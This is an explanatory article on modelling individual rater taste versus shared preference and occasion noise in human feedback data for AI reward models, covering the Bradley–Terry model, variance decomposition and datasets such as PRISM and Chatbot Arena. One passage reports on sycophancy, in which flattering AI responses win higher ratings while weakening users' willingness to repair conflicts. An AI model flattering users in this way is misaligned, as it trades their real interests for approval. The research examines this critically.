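# Separating a rater's individual taste from shared quality judgments

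## What a single choice mixes together

Developers gather much of the human feedback on AI systems by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and recording which one the person picks. The choice depends partly on what most people would prefer, partly on the person's own taste, and partly on chance factors such as mood, attention or a hasty reading. Developers need to know a person's taste to tailor an assistant to that person, but a single choice doesn't show how much taste influenced it.

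A *rater* is a person whose choices or scores are recorded under a persistent identifier, so an analyst can link their judgments. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, perhaps because it was right or because it was fuller or more careful, but the record holds only the choice.

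### From choices to rewards

A *reward model* turns a large number of preference pairs into a scoring function: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and higher numbers predict that people will choose the response. Developers often build one from a language model by swapping its last layer for a layer that outputs a single score, and then use the scores to train an assistant. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

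P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here, σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding ten points to every response's reward leaves these probabilities the same. As Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

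The idea behind the formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that a person shown the same two handwriting specimens on different days does not always prefer the same one. He therefore treated each impression as varying around a usual value, and estimated the distance between two specimens' usual values from how often one was preferred to the other. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, a review of how British exam boards compare scripts, Bramley (2007) explains that the Bradley–Terry model is the simplest case of Thurstone's law with a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

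The formula does not identify the person choosing. A *population reward model* is a reward model fitted in this way to the pooled choices of many raters. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that if such a model can fit its training data exactly, its predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another equals the share of raters who chose that answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. The model gives both answers about the same reward and serves neither user.

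### Shared preference, individual taste and occasion noise

The remedy is to give each rater a reward with two terms. For rater u and response A,

r_u(A) = s(A) + d_u(A).

The first term, s, is the *shared preference*: the part that most raters in a given population have in common. The second, d_u, is the rater's *deviation*, the term that an analyst adds to the population reward model to get this rater's reward. On any one occasion the rater picks A over B if

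[s(A) − s(B)] + [d_u(A) − d_u(B)] + ε > 0,

where ε is a fresh random draw each time. If ε follows a logistic distribution, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model again, with r_u in place of r. The deviation is there to capture *individual taste*, meaning whatever differs from the shared preference and comes back when the same rater judges again. *Occasion noise*, the ε, does not come back.

Li and colleagues represent each user as a common component plus a personal offset. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and setting every offset to zero in its method leaves an ordinary population reward model to compare against. In practice, the fitting also pulls each offset towards zero when few choices support it, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

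Occasion noise is large in the one small test that bears directly on AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. If every pair were equally close and nobody switched to a tie, 68% agreement would mean that people pick their own usual favourite only about 80% of the time.

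Recurrence helps distinguish a rater's real deviations from noise, but a deviation can recur for reasons other than taste. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe raters who interpret the instruction "choose the more helpful response" differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will deviate consistently, though they may disagree only about what the question means. The paper also argues that people often answer value-laden questions without a settled view, while choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are more reliable. Raters also differ in how careful they are. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a number β for each rater. A rater with β near zero chooses almost at random, and so often departs from the majority even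 without unusual taste.

### Why leniency cancels in pairs

Many datasets hold scores, say from 1 to 100, and scores bring in a further quantity: how generous the rater is in general. Call it ℓ_u. The scores that rater u gives to two responses are then

score(A) = s(A) + d_u(A) + ℓ_u + noise
score(B) = s(B) + d_u(B) + ℓ_u + noise.

Subtracting one line from the other removes ℓ_u. Bramley sets out this algebra for exam judges, some of whom find every script weaker than their colleagues do. If a lenient rater gives two answers 90 and 80 and a stern one gives them 60 and 50, they agree completely about the pair, since both put the first answer 10 points ahead. An analyst who mistook the 30-point gap between the raters for taste would conclude that the stern rater dislikes everything. A passing mood also cancels if it affects both responses equally; Thurstone noted that a generous mood raises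 a rater's judgment of both handwriting specimens together.

Leniency towards one kind of answer does not cancel, and should not, because it is part of d_u. In *Noise*, a summary of the book they wrote with Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make the same distinction using two criminal judges. One is tougher on average, which they call level noise. Both vary from day to day, which is occasion noise. The two would also rank the same ten cases differently, because each is softer on particular offences or defendants. This is pattern noise, and it reflects a judge's values and tastes. All three are defects in a courtroom, but pattern noise is what someone building a profile of one rater is looking for.

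But comparing pairs discards some information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that, even when people use a scale in arbitrarily different ways, methods that keep the scores can beat methods that keep only the order. The paper focuses on careful work such as peer review. It acknowledges that for quick crowdsourced tasks, rankings are often easier to give and scores may not even agree with them.

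### Three raters and three answers

Suppose that a prompt asks why the Moon has phases. One answer explains correctly, in a bulleted list, that we see different amounts of the Moon's sunlit half. Another gives the same explanation in prose. A third blames the Earth's shadow, which is wrong. Let the shared rewards be 4.5 for the list, 4 for the prose and 0 for the wrong answer. Ana and Ben like lists somewhat more than the average rater (deviations of +0.5 for the list and −0.5 for the prose), and Chloe leans the other way (−1 and +1). Nobody has a deviation on the wrong answer. The Bradley–Terry model then gives:

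| Pair (first against second) | Shared gap | Gap for Ana and Ben | Gap for Chloe | Ana or Ben picks the first | Chloe picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List against wrong | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99% | 97% |
| Prose against wrong | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 97% | 99% |
| List against prose | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 82% | 18% |

All three raters reject the wrong answer nearly every time, so those choices reveal almost nothing about a rater's individual taste. Suppose a new rater is equally likely to have Ana's taste or Chloe's. If they prefer the list to the wrong answer on ten prompts of this kind, the probability that they share Ana's taste rises from 50% to 56%. Choosing the list over prose just once would instead raise it to 82%, and doing so a second time would raise it to 95%.

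Even the informative pair gives misleading results fairly often. Ana picks the prose 18% of the time, and all three raters choose according to their usual tastes in only about 55% of rounds. A single split on format could therefore reflect either the raters' tastes or chance.

Another rater, Dan, believes the story about the Earth's shadow and picks the wrong answer whenever he sees it. Because he makes this choice consistently and the other raters choose differently, the calculation includes his mistaken belief in his deviation, just as it would a personal preference.

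### Shared is not the same as good

If most raters believed what Dan believes, the wrong answer would have the highest shared reward. The shared term records what a population tends to choose, which may not match quality. The field's terms tend to blur this distinction. For instance, *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) splits a reward into a personalized part and a "general-quality" part. Li and colleagues suggest that the common component covers things like factuality and safety, while people differ on style.

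Preferences about style are also partly shared. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference for longer responses is weaker. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response would match 57.7% of the human choices in PRISM and 57.1% of those in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. These figures don't isolate the effect of style, since longer and better organised answers may also contain more information. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's own arena, warns that longer or more confident answers may win even when their information is no better.

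Flattery is the more worrying case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on interpersonal conflicts with 1,604 people. Participants rated a flattering model's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter, yet they were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a hypothetical case and 10% less willing after a live conversation about a conflict of their own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o. Users who tried the update before release liked it, but the company began withdrawing it three days after launch because the model had become too agreeable.

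Researchers still dispute how general this liking is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each response in three preference datasets validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (an early Anthropic dataset), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a study of raters in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favored the more validating response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but the less validating one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. A "shared" preference is therefore specific to a pool of raters and the question they answered, and a rater who looks unusual compared with one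 pool may look ordinary compared with another.

The population reward model can also be wrong about the preferences of the raters it is meant to represent. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited pairs to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or length. The features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36). If a model overrates jargon, a typical rater compared with it will seem to have a personal dislike of jargon.

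### What a user profile is for

A *user profile* is a written description of one rater's preferences that a model uses to predict that rater's choices or tailor responses to them. Profiles can draw on what people say about themselves and on what their past choices imply. Adding personal information does not always improve the result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers written with and without access to their stored details. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of cases and the plain one in 41.9%. For reward models, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the benefit of adding a profile depended on the underlying model.

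The profile "prefers clear, accurate answers" is true of Chloe but changes no prediction about any pair. The population reward model already scores both correct answers far above the wrong one, and the list and the prose are equally clear and accurate, so the profile doesn't help predict which of those two she will choose. Adding "prefers prose to bulleted lists, unlike most people" reverses the prediction for that pair, which the population model gets wrong for her 82% of the time.

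"Likes bulleted lists" is also true of Ana, and it describes a deviation because she picks the list 82% of the time, while the pooled choices of the three raters would suggest 61%. But the population model already predicts the list. The profile only makes that prediction more confident, so it doesn't improve *held-out accuracy*, the share of pairs kept out of fitting on which a model predicts the rater's choice. A generic trait can still be worth including in a profile if the rater holds it to an unusual degree. Someone who will take a curt, badly formatted answer over a friendly one for a small gain in accuracy differs from most people. A profile that records this trade-off gives a reward model information that "prefers accurate answers" leaves out.

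## Checking that the data can reveal individual taste

An analyst can write "prefers prose to bulleted lists, unlike most people" in Chloe's profile only if they know which choices were hers and what other people chose when they saw the same answers. Chloe must also have seen enough pairs with one answer in prose and the other in a list. It helps to know whether she would make the same choices again. The main preference datasets all fall short on at least one of these points, and careful modelling only partly compensates.

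### What anonymous choices hide

Some datasets can't reveal individual taste. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 comparisons, does not separate one rater's choices from another's.

When votes on a pair split evenly between A and B, every rater may be indifferent, or half may favour A by a reward gap of 2, and so pick it 88% of the time, while the other half favour B by the same amount. No number of anonymous votes can distinguish these two cases, but having each rater judge the pair twice can. Indifferent raters would give the same answer both times 50% of the time, while raters with these opposed tastes would do so 79% of the time.

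*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves two general results of this kind for a population with several types of user. One is that anonymous choices are not enough to determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose two-thirds of raters favour response A by 1 point of reward and the other third favour response B by 3. A wins 50.3% of the votes, although B's average reward is a third of a point higher. The votes would be the same if everybody very slightly preferred A.

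The other result, which Shirali and colleagues prove, is that without information about who chose, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance between raters in the reward gap for a given pair. An M-estimator sets its parameters by minimising a loss summed over the data, as standard reward model fitting does. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. The shared gap is the same for everyone, so this variance comes entirely from d_u(A) − d_u(B), the part that a profile has to capture.

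The proof does not rule out other kinds of method, and the paper acknowledges that methods with extra assumptions might recover the user types. When a population contains different types of user, its pooled choices generally don't fit any single Bradley–Terry model, so anonymous data may contain some trace of those differences. But a poor fit can have many other causes.

Two labels from the same person get round the problem. Let J₁ be the probability that one person picks A on both occasions, and J₂ the probability that they pick A and then B. The paper's estimate is

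variance between raters ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)²,

where m is the average reward gap and σ′(m) is the slope of the logistic curve at that point. J₁ + J₂ is A's overall share of the votes. If every rater had the same probability p of picking A, J₁ would equal p² and the top line would be zero. For the raters with opposed tastes, J₁ is 0.395 and A's share is 0.5, which leaves 0.145. Dividing by the squared slope turns this variance in probabilities into a variance in rewards, here 2.3. The true value is 4. The formula treats the curve as a straight line, so it falls short when tastes differ this much. With gaps of only 0.5 in each direction, it gives 0.24 against a true 0.25.

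The two labels do not have to be for the same pair. Shirali and colleagues train a model on different comparisons by the same person, then use it to estimate the joint probability of two labels on a single pair. A dataset without repeats is therefore enough if the model generalises to this case, which is absent from its training data. The estimate only measures how much raters differ, and learning what Chloe likes requires many more of her choices.

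### Three datasets with identifiers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 crowdworkers about their backgrounds and values and then asked each for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of 21 models answered. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, offering two versions of each reply. These later replies were more alike and their scores closer together, so the opening turn probably carries most of the information about taste. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't influence the scores, which leaves little chance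 to find out who likes long answers.

For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each chose one of four responses at every turn, with instructions to follow their own opinion. The annotators began with prompts supplied by the researchers, so that many people judged the same responses, and then wrote their own prompts. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed attention or quality checks.

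Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The platform derives each voter's identifier from their network address, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), so two people in one household may count as one rater, and someone who votes from both home and work may count as two. *Chatbot Arena* also describes a test that flags addresses whose votes depart from the historical pattern. Deleting flagged users may remove people with unusual tastes as well as malicious voters.

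| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Pseudonymous ID linked to a survey | Annotator ID | Hashed network address |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 | 491,867 identifiers (August 2024 log) |
| Who writes the prompts | The rater | Researchers first, then the rater | The rater |
| Several raters on the same responses | No | 2,582 sets with at least 10 raters each | Not by design |
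| Planned repeats by one rater | None described | None described | None described |
| Comparisons per rater | Median 19 | Median 67 | Mean below 4 |
| Source of the responses | Up to four of 21 models, then two samples from the favourite | One model, mostly under instructions to vary the values | Two models |

### When raters choose their own topics

PRISM participants and Arena visitors write their own prompts, so two raters rarely judge the same pair. Differences in what people ask about can therefore look like differences in taste. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if they had the same taste in answers as everyone else.

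In PRISM, the topics participants raised varied with their identity. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted who raised them. Of the estimated effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel. Model rankings also varied with the subject. The model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of claude-2.

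An analyst can correct for topic by comparing each of Chloe's choices with the population reward model's prediction for that prompt. This works as long as the model is accurate on the subjects she raises. If she is the only rater who asks about medieval music, and the model scores answers about it inaccurately, its errors will be counted as part of her deviation from the population.

People's preferences still seem to differ when the topic is fixed. Kirk and colleagues found such differences within groups of nearly identical prompts, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. But the platform drew models separately for each conversation, so these people were generally not comparing the same answers. Community Alignment's shared prompts solve that problem, but they leave out some of the topics on which people disagree most. The researchers used a language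 model to write the prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects.

### Repeats and changing standards

The direct way to separate taste from occasion noise is to show the same person the same pair again, as in the small experiment where ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. Chen and colleagues found the closest equivalent in Chatbot Arena, 3,437 unplanned cases in which one identifier voted on the same two models more than a month apart. These are not repeats of a preference pair, because the prompts and answers may have differed.

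Without true repeats, an analyst can look for similar contrasts. If Chloe picks prose over a list on two different prompts, her preference has recurred. The analyst must know what the answers looked like to do this, but the log of about 1.8 million votes that Chen and colleagues used contains no text.

The timing of repeat ratings also matters, because people's standards change over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It rose by a similar amount when they compared each identifier only with itself. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Someone who scores answers again after several months may therefore look harsher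 or less consistent even if they still prefer the same answers. Repeating a choice between two answers is safer, though a flat average could still hide individual tastes that changed in opposite directions.

### Enough pairs from each person

Large datasets can contain little data on any one rater. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, looked for people with enough data to test personalised reward models. One Arena release with full text had 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. They kept 131 of those users, with a median of 7 pairs each. From PRISM they kept 723 people, with a median of 22. They required at least five pairs per user, but they also dropped prompts with little scope for personalisation and pairs on which five AI judges largely agreed, so a lack of data per user does not explain all of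 the exclusions. The PRISM median also overstates how much data each person provided, since four scored answers make six pairs from only four judgments.

Ana picks lists over prose 82% of the time, against a pooled 61%. After 7 pairs that set a list against prose, the standard error on her observed rate is about 15 percentage points, so the 21-point difference is hard to distinguish from luck. The standard error falls to 8 points after 22 pairs and to 5 after 67, the Community Alignment median. These figures assume that every pair sets a list against prose. If only one in ten does, a typical Community Alignment rater supplies about seven useful pairs.

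### Candidates that give raters something to disagree about

A rater who wants an answer grounded in religious faith cannot show that preference if every answer is secular. To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast.

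The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Each prompt came with one answer from each end of a dimension, a balanced answer, and a default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B. People varied widely within every country, and the five countries looked similar, so nationality would have been a poor substitute for individual data.

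The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge where the answers fell. In English, nearly all the models landed in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and Zhang and colleagues report that the models' responses matched only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension and counted the people who scored at or above both minimums. The 41% is therefore the share of people within the models' range of values, not how often a model gave someone the answer they wanted.

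The 41% figure also excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these because the default usually duplicated the secular-rational or self-expression option. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in each country still lean towards survival values. The mismatch is probably real but smaller than the 41% suggests.

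Builders of preference datasets usually generate candidates by sampling one or more models independently, which adds little variety. If each draw has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer, a set of four will include one only 15% of the time. Averaged across the models, 15% of sets did include a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably help.

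As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

They tested the effect on learning with PRISM's prompts. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best fitted a chosen value, and the researchers used those picks to steer two Llama models towards that value. The same judge then compared each steered model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. With direct preference optimisation, a common training method, the smaller model's win rate for traditional values was 49% when the candidate answers were independent samples from one model, 56% when they were PRISM's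 original answers from 21 models, and 81% when they were negatively correlated samples. Negatively correlated samples did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary samples fail to teach these values. That is slightly too strong, since PRISM's original answers produced win rates of up to 65%, though most were close to 50%. An automated judge supplied the labels, so inconsistent raters cannot explain the weak results, which suggests that the candidate answers were the problem. However, the experiment taught one value from thousands of prompts and did not try to recover one person's taste from a few dozen choices. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested the remedy on only two dimensions. Deliberately contrasting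 answers may also exaggerate how much taste matters in everyday use, where people seldom see such a range.

### Raters who differ enough from one another

With so few choices from each person, most personalised reward models borrow information across raters. They learn a common set of features from everybody and then a few weights for each individual. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out when this is efficient. If φ(A) lists a response's values on J hidden features and λ_u lists rater u's weights on them, then

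r_u(A) = λ_u · φ(A).

Kang's condition is that the raters' weights together span every direction in which an error about the features could change someone's best response. It is sufficient for the average of λ_u λ_uᵀ over the raters to have full rank, which requires at least J raters. Suppose answers differ in format and warmth, and every rater values lists and warmth in the same ratio. Their choices then depend only on one fixed combination of the two features, so the average matrix has rank one. A model fitted to these raters has no basis for choosing answers for a newcomer who wants lists without warmth.

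When the condition holds, a simple learner that acts on its current best estimate has a total loss that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth is slow, so a lack of diversity may make personalisation inefficient but not impossible.

The proof assumes that each rater has one best answer to every prompt, better than every other by some minimum margin. This assumption is doubtful when good answers are nearly tied, which is where individual taste is easiest to see. Kang's evidence comes only from simulations. The main one had ten artificial users and ten features, and its losses levelled off early in runs of 400,000 rounds. The simulation's diversity measure uses the users' true weights, so an analyst cannot compute it directly for the raters in PRISM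 or Community Alignment.

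## Measuring how much of the variation is individual

Before fitting a deviation for each rater, an analyst needs to know how large the stable differences between raters are. The analyst can't separate taste from chance using a single round of choices, so they compare how often raters agree with one another to how often each rater repeats a choice.

### Four sources of variation in a score

The method is easiest to follow with scores. If rater u scores response A, then

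score = average + s(A) + ℓ_u + d_u(A) + ε,

where s(A) is the shared preference, ℓ_u the rater's general leniency, d_u(A) the rater's individual taste and ε the occasion noise. If these terms vary independently, the variance of the scores is the sum of four *variance components*:

total variance = V_shared + V_leniency + V_taste + V_noise.

V_shared is large when some responses appeal more than others to every rater. V_taste is large when raters consistently differ from each other in how they rank the same responses.

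If each rater scores each response only once, taste and noise can't be separated, because only their sum shows up in the score. Suppose the other terms predict that Chloe will give an answer 60, and she gives it 70. The extra ten points could be all taste, all noise or any mixture. Other people's scores for that answer don't help, because taste and noise both differ from rater to rater. More raters and more responses would make the estimate of V_taste + V_noise more precise, but wouldn't show how much of the total comes from each. Asking Chloe to score the same answer again would, because her taste affects both scores equally while the noise changes each time.

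Two correlations are enough to make the division. Let r_self be the correlation between a rater's first and second scores for the same responses, and r_other the correlation between two different raters' scores. Leniency adds the same amount to everything a rater scores, so it drops out of both:

r_self = (V_shared + V_taste) / (V_shared + V_taste + V_noise)
r_other = V_shared / (V_shared + V_taste + V_noise).

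Leniency aside, r_other is therefore the shared part of the variance, r_self − r_other is the individual part, and 1 − r_self is noise.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports how closely people's ratings of photographs correlated with their own second ratings (r_self) and with other people's ratings (r_other). When they rated how masculine or feminine a face looked, r_self was 0.87 and r_other was 0.79, so 79% of the variance was shared, 8% was individual and 13% was noise. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so 37% was shared, 25% was individual and 38% was noise. Most of the 63% that raters didn't share on dominance was therefore noise, but r_other alone can't separate noise from individual taste.

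Researchers disagree about how to interpret leniency. A rater who gives every voice a high score may like voices more than other raters do, or may just use the top of the scale more freely. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the rater-by-item term as individual. That is also the right choice for preference pairs, where a rater's leniency applies to both items and cancels out.

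AI responses are more complicated to analyze than photographs because each response belongs to a prompt. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well eight language models had summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. Differences between sentences accounted for 18.8% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between models for 0.7%. If every model summarizes a sentence badly, the low ratings add to the shared variance but don't help predict which of two answers to that sentence a rater will prefer. An analyst studying choices should therefore compare scores within a prompt.

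### From scores to choices

A preference pair records only which response won, so the analyst has to work back from rates of agreement. The rater picks A when the reward gap, which combines a shared part, an individual part and noise, is above zero. Assume that across pairs the three parts are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero. If ρ is the correlation between the gaps behind two choices, the choices agree with probability

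P(agree) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The variables have opposite signs when the arrow points forward along one line and backward along the other, which happens for a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the rate of agreement, which is 50% when ρ is 0 and 100% when ρ is 1.

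When two raters judge the same pair, ρ is the shared fraction of the variance, and when one rater judges it twice, ρ is the shared and individual fractions combined. Suppose two raters agree on 65% of pairs and one rater agrees with herself on 80%. Solving the formula for ρ gives sin(0.15π) = 0.454 for two raters and sin(0.30π) = 0.809 for one rater judging twice. About 45% of the variance is therefore shared, 36% is individual and 19% is noise.

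The same formula gives the highest accuracy a model could reach. A perfect population reward model would estimate s exactly and always predict the response with the higher shared reward. Its prediction correlates with the rater's gap at √0.454 = 0.674, so it would be right 73.5% of the time. A perfect personal model would also estimate the rater's deviation exactly, which would raise the correlation to √0.809 = 0.899 and the accuracy to 85.6%. No model predicting in advance could do better, because only noise remains. The two models would make different predictions on 23% of pairs, and the personal model would be right on 76% of those.

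In this example, personalisation could add at most 12 percentage points, even with unlimited data on every rater. This limit depends heavily on how consistent raters are with themselves. The next table shows how it changes with self-consistency when agreement between raters stays at 65%.

| One rater agrees with herself | Individual part | Noise | Perfect population model | Perfect personal model | Most that personalisation can add |
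|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | 55% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0 points |
| 68% | 8% | 46% | 73.5% | 76.1% | 2.6 points |
| 80% | 36% | 19% | 73.5% | 85.6% | 12.1 points |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 73.5% | 92.9% | 19.4 points |

Without repeated judgments, an analyst who sees 65% agreement between raters cannot tell which row applies. The 68% row uses the self-agreement figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which may be too low because switches to a tie count as changes. If the raters in that test agreed with one another 65% of the time, which is only a guess, perfect knowledge of each person's taste would add less than 3 points.

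Normal distributions are assumed for convenience, and the true ceilings could differ. Suppose a rater is certain about 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. She will agree with herself on 80% of repeats, and no model can predict more than 80% of her choices. If every pair is equally hard instead, 80% agreement means that she picks her usual favourite 88.7% of the time, so a model could predict up to 88.7% of her choices. Whatever the distribution, the ceiling for a perfect personal model lies between 80% and 88.7%. By the same argument, 65% agreement between raters puts the ceiling for a perfect population model between 65% and 77%.

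The calculation also treats all raters as equally consistent and every repeat as a fresh judgment. Someone who remembers their earlier answer will look more consistent than they are. Someone who habitually clicks the left-hand response will too, unless the responses swap sides the second time. The percentages apply only to the kind of pair tested. Adding pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong would raise both rates of agreement and make the shared part look larger, even if nobody's tastes changed.

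Estimating the individual part requires many repeated pairs. With 100 repeats, a measured self-agreement of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. A change of 4 points in either direction would move the estimated individual part from 36% to 27% or 42%. With 20 repeats from one person, the standard error is 9 points. An analyst can therefore estimate the average individual part for a group with a reasonable number of repeats, but estimating it for Chloe alone would be hard.

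### What research on taste has measured

Psychologists who study beauty commonly separate private from shared taste with a method from a 2006 study by Hönekopp, who had people rate the attractiveness of faces twice and found that the two kinds of taste mattered about equally. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale twice, a week apart. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and the other half had to set theirs aside and judge how much people in general would like each picture.

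The percentages below come from the study's variance estimates. They exclude leniency and some very small differences between the two sessions. Rows may not sum to 100 because of rounding.

| What the women rated | Shared | Individual | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, own taste | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Faces, other people's taste | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Abstract art, own taste | 19% | 55% | 27% |
| Abstract art, other people's taste | 21% | 44% | 36% |

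Under the formula for pairs, the own-taste figures for faces imply accuracy ceilings of about 75% for a perfect population model and 85% for a perfect personal one. For abstract art, the ceilings would be about 64% and 83%. People were nearly as consistent about paintings as about faces: the average correlation between a person's own two sets of ratings was 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. But they agreed with one another much less about paintings, so a personal model could improve on a population model by about 19 percentage points for paintings, compared with 10 for faces.

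Among the women who judged other people's taste, 44% of the variance for artworks was still individual, even though they were all trying to estimate the same thing. They evidently held different and fairly stable beliefs about what other people like. The rater-by-item term includes such beliefs along with taste. A rater who has to choose "the better response" may likewise be guessing what most users would want, and two raters who guess differently will appear to have different tastes.

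Leder and colleagues' results also show how a common reliability statistic can mislead. Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a whole panel's average ratings, was 0.92 for the artworks, but the average correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2. Both figures are correct, because averaging over nearly fifty people cancels most individual differences. A high alpha shows that the panel's average is dependable, but gives almost no indication of whether that average suits any one member.

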